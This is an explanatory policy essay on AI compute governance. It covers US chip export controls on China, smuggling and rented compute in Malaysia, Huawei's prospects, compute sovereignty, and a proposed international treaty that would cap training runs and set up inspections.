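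Measuring how far Chinese companies lag doesn't show how much of the lag the controls caused, because nobody can observe the same companies without the controls. DeepSeek, the usual example of a company that succeeded despite the controls, benefited from chips bought before they took effect and chips they didn't initially cover. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the best AI chips available, by mid-2022. DeepSeek said it had trained on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

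In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, the analyst Gregory Allen questioned whether DeepSeek had used only H800s. He pointed out that a company with illegal H100s would have a reason to hide them, and that smugglers were moving H100s in bulk by early 2024. These points justify caution about DeepSeek's account but are not evidence that it was false.

There are clearer signs that the controls make Chinese developers' work harder. One company had staff carry suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train a model on rented servers there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. The company first signed the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, but later had to register a company in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for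 at least the next few years.

A shortage of compute may affect sales more than benchmark scores, because a popular service needs many chips to run. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of chips to serve customers could explain the gap, but so could lower prices in China and the free release of many Chinese models.

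### Have clusters stayed in American hands?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and belongs to American companies, but the export controls probably deserve little credit for this. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much compute American companies could place abroad. Even without it, the five American hyperscalers raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. They had the customers and the money to buy most of the chips anyway. Export controls helped mainly by keeping Chinese companies from bidding for the same chips.

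In one respect the controls may have worked against this aim. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Part of the demand came from Chinese companies that could not get the chips at home and rented them in Malaysia instead. Companies were also stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, and American firms such as Microsoft were building in Malaysia for ordinary commercial reasons.

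American influence over clusters abroad is easier to see. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry let data centres make their own decisions about Nvidia servers. By the end of November 2026 the government had told operators that use the most advanced chips to follow the new BIS rule, according to The Rakyat Post. Malaysia still has no specific laws against re-exporting chips, according to the government, although it has required permits for some exports since 2025. Malaysian companies may now follow the American rule more reliably than their own government could compel them to.

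### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 86 per cent of a $67 billion home market by 2030, as Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports.

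Besides lost sales, the critics worry that the controls help Huawei improve its products. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading developers keep finding its faults, and Nvidia also uses what it learns from them to design its next chips. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips now give Huawei the same help. Epoch AI, which is generally sceptical of Huawei's prospects, thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, although so far the effect is small. American companies would then lose influence over which chips and software Chinese developers use, and eventually face a stronger competitor in other countries.

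The main reply is that Huawei lacks memory and manufacturing capacity, not customers. If it can already sell every chip it makes, more demand will not lead it to make more chips. McGuire therefore argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep the controls. According to Council on Foreign Relations figures summarised by TrendForce, the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, and will be about 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei does not plan to have a chip better than the H200 until then. On this view, selling H200s to China would increase the country's computing power but do little to hold Huawei back.

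Chinese buyers would also be unlikely to return to Nvidia if Washington dropped the controls. Beijing still presses them to buy Chinese chips, with exceptions for large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of Huawei's growth is therefore due to Beijing's policy and would have happened without the US controls.

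For the next year or two, the reply seems stronger than the criticism. It depends on the controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which are separate from those on finished chips, so the United States could in principle sell more chips to China and still restrict the equipment Huawei's suppliers need. The criticism may become stronger around 2028, when Epoch AI expects memory to be less of a constraint and the weakness of Huawei's individual chips to matter more. Money and experience from captive customers can do little to help Huawei produce better chips today, but at that point they could help it design them.

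## Should one country hold this much control over AI compute?

About 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, and five American companies owned almost the same share of the world total at the end of 2025. People who accept these figures disagree about what governments should do. Some want the US government to defend its lead and use it to set safety rules, while others want it to sell American chips widely so that the rest of the world builds on them. Many governments want compute subject to their own laws. Some researchers think any such concentration is dangerous and want limits that would also apply to the United States.

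### Defending the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the security case in a television interview on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A country with more compute can run more copies of its models to search its software for weaknesses, and can probably find many before an enemy does.

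Supporters of an American lead also make a safety argument. A country that supplies the chips can attach conditions to them, as the Biden administration tried to do by requiring foreign data centres to meet security standards. A country that is well ahead can also delay a risky training run without losing its lead, but it probably won't delay if its rival is only a few weeks behind.

Critics object that a lead in AI lets a country adopt safety rules without falling behind, but gives nobody a reason to write them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United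 States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. If the United States has few rules because it wants to protect its lead, a bigger lead may not result in more of them.

The lead may also be too short to be very useful. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

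Defenders of the lead can reply that six months is still useful. Anthropic's pause in 2026 lasted several weeks and OpenAI's first pause lasted two, so a company with a lead of several months could pause many times and still be ahead. A lead might also help in negotiations. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. By that reasoning, a wider gap might make Beijing more willing to accept limits, though it might also lead Beijing to spend more on its own chips.

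The security argument is the better supported of the two. American officials have used their control of chips to restrict China, but not to set binding safety rules for American training runs, and they have no clear power to stop a run.

### Selling American chips to the rest of the world

Trump's Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The order presents wide use of American technology as a way to extend the US lead and make other countries less dependent on American adversaries. Developers who have learned to use Nvidia's software are unlikely to switch to Huawei's without a good reason. Foreign sales also pay for research on the next generation of chips.

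Restrictions may lead customers to seek other suppliers. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank thinks cloud companies in Malaysia may buy from several chip suppliers in future to reduce their reliance on one, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). For now, few suppliers can offer enough comparable chips.

The obvious objection is that whoever rents American chips can use them. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Not all of that capacity is for AI. Nvidia limits its cloud partners there to 49 per cent Chinese business, so a partner can comply and still rent nearly half its capacity to Chinese companies.

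Supporters of exports answer that a country which depends on American chips will help to enforce American rules. In November, the day after Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysian officials said they would advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). This is good evidence of American influence, but over a small matter, since giving up seven companies is much easier than giving up half of a market.

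Cooperation has also been less close than such cases suggest. Singapore's authorities said in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025. Without such help, a country that is willing to enforce American rules may lack the evidence to do so.

The export rule of November 2026 applies a narrower version of this policy. Most buyers in five countries now need a licence, but companies with an American headquarters or parent do not. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank therefore expect demand for data centres in Malaysia to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. American technology would still spread, but more of it would belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft and less to local companies. Parts of the Gulf agreements go further, since G42 may have to become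 American to keep its easy access to chips.

### What would it take to have compute of one's own?

If a government depends on foreign compute, another government might cut off the supply or demand the data. American law can require an American cloud company to hand over a customer's data even if the server is in Frankfurt, and Chinese law gives Beijing similar powers over Chinese companies. Supporters of *compute sovereignty* therefore want important AI work to run on machines that their own courts and ministers control.

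Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide the idea into three levels:

- how much AI compute is on a country's territory
- the nationality of the companies that own the data centres
- the nationality of the companies that supply the chips

A country can do well on one level and badly on another. The data centre in the Malaysian example is on Malaysian territory, but its owner is Singaporean and its chips are American. Stargate UAE is on Emirati territory and the planned owner of its chips is Emirati, but the chips are American. Huawei's data centre in Horinger is Chinese on all three levels, and Amazon's New Carlisle site is American on all three.

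Hawkins and her co-authors studied nine leading public cloud companies that together have about 70 per cent of the global market. They counted 225 cloud regions, each a group of large, interconnected data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of those countries had equipment for training models. The other nine could at best run models trained elsewhere.

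The study is useful for showing which countries have any public AI cloud, since most have none. It is less useful for comparing how much they have, because it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private clusters, such as Meta's Prometheus, and national supercomputers that do not sell cloud services, so a country with a large national supercomputer could have more compute of its own than the study suggests.

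European cloud companies are small by world standards, but the researchers found that they had a "non-negligible role" in their own region. Buying from one of them changes the answer on the second level but not the third, because the company still has to get its chips from an American designer or, if it can, a Chinese one.

The main difficulty for this position is at the chip level. Only the United States and China can currently afford to control every layer, according to *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute. American companies sell "sovereign" services that keep data and staff in the customer's country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often change the form of a customer's dependence on the seller. For example, a French ministry might keep its data in Paris but still rely on the American company for updates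 and replacement chips.

Independence also takes time, and a hospital that waits five years for a domestic cloud goes without AI in the meantime. CSET points out that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can be worth more than controlling it.

*Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country does not need to control everything, and proposes that countries pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible. The reserve would keep essential services running while they found another supplier, and a supplier that knew this would have less to gain from threatening them.

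This seems right up to a point, because export controls let BIS refuse a new shipment but not switch off H100s already running in Munich. A pool of installed chips might therefore last several years after the supply stopped. It would gradually fall behind newer chips, so it is better protection against a short dispute than a long one, and more useful for running models than for training new ones at the frontier.

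### Europe, China and Malaysia

The European Union collects more information about models and data centres than the US federal government does. Under its AI Act, a developer that wants to sell a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission if training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The notice is due within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that the model will reach it. An American developer may therefore have to report a training run in Texas to the Commission but not to any US federal agency. However, the notice covers only the model and does not give the Commission a register of clusters.

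A separate EU regulation of 2024 requires data centre operators to report annually on their sites' energy and water use, installed power and reuse of waste heat. It applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 340 H100s, so it covers far smaller sites than the energy bills before Congress would. Like those bills, it does not require operators to report which models their machines run.

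Europe also wants more computing power of its own. In April 2025 the European Commission planned up to five "gigafactories", public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and hoped to raise €20 billion for them. If every chip were a B200, the five would supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 had at the end of November 2026. They could still train very large models, but they would not change Europe's share of the world's compute much.

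Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, with stricter standards of European ownership and location for more sensitive work. The aim is in effect to keep non-European companies from running the cloud infrastructure for sensitive tasks, which is more modest and more realistic than replacing American clouds altogether.

China is also trying to become independent in chips. Bessent attributes the "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 to the country's efforts to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Since 2022, a state programme called "East Data, West Computing" has steered data centres towards ten clusters, several of them in western regions with cheap electricity. Horinger is in one of these clusters. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have to register with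 the country's internet regulator. Chinese officials may therefore know a good deal about their own industry, but other governments learn little from these arrangements.

Malaysia does not have its own AI chips or a large cloud company, so it has to rely on the first level, control of its territory. Until now, it has known little about what happens there. Companies do not need a licence to import AI chips, and operators do not have to name their end users. In late November, the trade ministry still had no details of data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

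Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Applicants for new sites would also have to name the operators and locations, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The country has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running. Johari wants to make sure that companies importing restricted chips use them in Malaysia. He said some had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them.

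The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) summarises Tom's Hardware's objection to the plan, which is that nobody can work out how many chips a site has from its power use alone. A sudden drop in electricity use could still show that chips had left. Johari has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. Without either, an operator could truthfully report 10,000 imported chips and sell 2,000 of them the following month.

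Many operators rent out only floor space, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own servers. These operators may not know who uses the chips, and their contracts often promise confidentiality. An analyst at MBSB Research therefore wants the government to set up a secure way to report before it demands customers' names.

Johari later said that the reporting duty would cover only chips under US export controls. This limits paperwork, but it also means that the US government will decide which chips Malaysia counts. A data centre that used only Huawei chips would apparently have nothing to report. Malaysia would be using its own law mainly to help enforce US export controls, although its ministers could also use the information for their own purposes, such as planning the electricity grid.

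Malaysia would lose a great deal if it had to choose between American chips and Chinese customers, so a disclosure law that lets it keep most of both is an attractive compromise. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion ($14.5 billion), while China and Singapore each invested around RM38 billion. The digital ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027.

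### Limits that would bind everyone

Other critics of American control don't want more countries to share it, because they think very advanced AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Scher and colleagues argue that, on the present course, a private company will probably build the first *superintelligence*, an AI much better than people at all mental tasks. Perhaps one to ten individuals would then control the most powerful technology in the world, if anyone could control it at all. Scher and colleagues would prefer that nobody build it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

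The draft treaty would ban large training runs and require approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones. The table shows how long two clusters would take to reach each limit if their chips averaged 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| Limit | Operations | With 100,000 H100s | With 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring begin | 10²² | 4 minutes | 18 days |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 42 minutes | 6 months |
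| Ban on training a new model | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 5 years |

These limits are very strict. The ban on new models starts at a hundredth of the training computation that Biden's order would only have required companies to report. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so no one could train a model like it again. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility, and the second column of times shows why. The owner of a smaller group could secretly train a model, but would need about five years to break the main ban. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s, just under the limit in the American export rule, could break it in 39 days.

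### From a declaration to an inspection

Suppose the treaty were in force and an American company had 50,000 chips in Ohio. The process would run roughly as follows.

1. The company declares the chips to the US government, and the government passes the information to the treaty's technical body.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with records from the factories and sellers. If the factories shipped 60,000 chips to the company, somebody has to explain the other 10,000.
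3. Inspectors get continuing physical access to the site. They check whether the chips are running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.
4. If the company wants to do a training run above 10²² operations, the US government reports it before it starts. The company may use only methods on an approved list.
5. If another country suspects an undeclared site, it can ask for a *challenge inspection*, a visit that the host has not offered.

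Governments would also use satellites, spies, power records and whistleblowers to look for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues hope that devices on the chips will eventually do some of the inspectors' work, but they do not rely on these devices at first.

The second step is the hardest. Someone with 10,000 H100s could break the main ban in about three days, and the world had some 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A count that missed only one chip in 2,000 could therefore still miss enough for a secret project. Governments are far from that precision, since the best available estimate of the chips smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Factory records can help officials count new chips, but they would have to search for the old ones.

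Better training methods would also weaken the limits. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after just over four years a run of 10²² operations could do what took 10²⁴ at the start. Sixteen H100s could then do in 18 days what once took them five years. This is why the draft also bans some research on AI methods, though its drafters admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. Enforcing the ban would mean interviewing and watching scientists, since a new method may not need a large building.

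*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, instead proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Holders of large amounts of compute would report their use to their own government and to the agency. Eventually the hardware would report its use directly to the agency as well as to the holder. Member countries would agree on the limits through the agency, which could lower them as methods improved. The founding members would be the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips, a wider group than the two governments that would run the other treaty.

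### Easier to start, harder to trust

Concentration makes such a treaty easier to start. The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the AI compute added since 2022, so an agreement between them would cover most of the world's large clusters. Inspectors could begin with a few dozen companies and the factories in Taiwan. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but there is a precedent for including it. It accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with Washington and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

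Spreading compute to more countries would make inspection harder, because each national cluster would add another site and perhaps another government that does not want inspectors there. People who want compute under their own country's laws and people who want a treaty both dislike American dominance, but their remedies conflict.

The same concentration gives other countries reasons to distrust the result. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council initially has two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus and approves challenge inspections, so either country could apparently block one on its own territory. India or Brazil would have to rely on two governments that had kept their existing models and chips. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. A poorer country could reasonably suspect that safety was a pretext for keeping it behind,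 particularly after Washington had spent years using the same controls for its own advantage.

The drafters reply that other countries could join the council later, and that the two leaders have to be satisfied first because no treaty could work without them. Members would also keep their own means of checking. The drafters recognise that governments might abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more.

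That answer is more convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, a risk that would justify a lot of inconvenience. A reader who thinks the chance is much smaller will give more weight to the medicines and other benefits that a long halt would delay. That reader could still find the inspection system useful if it had higher limits and a reporting requirement instead of a ban.

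The drafters do not expect governments to accept the full treaty soon, and they concede that the United States would give up its lead under it. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Talks between Washington and Beijing have not yet produced even these first steps on compute.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments expected the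 next exchange by the end of November.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the summit on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue that month.

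The summit took place three days after Washington published its rule on rented computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle. McGuire thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit.

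None of the announced agreements limits training runs or requires either country to declare its clusters. The incident channel is much less ambitious, but it too depends on what governments know about their own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. So far, only state laws such as California's require such reports in the United States.
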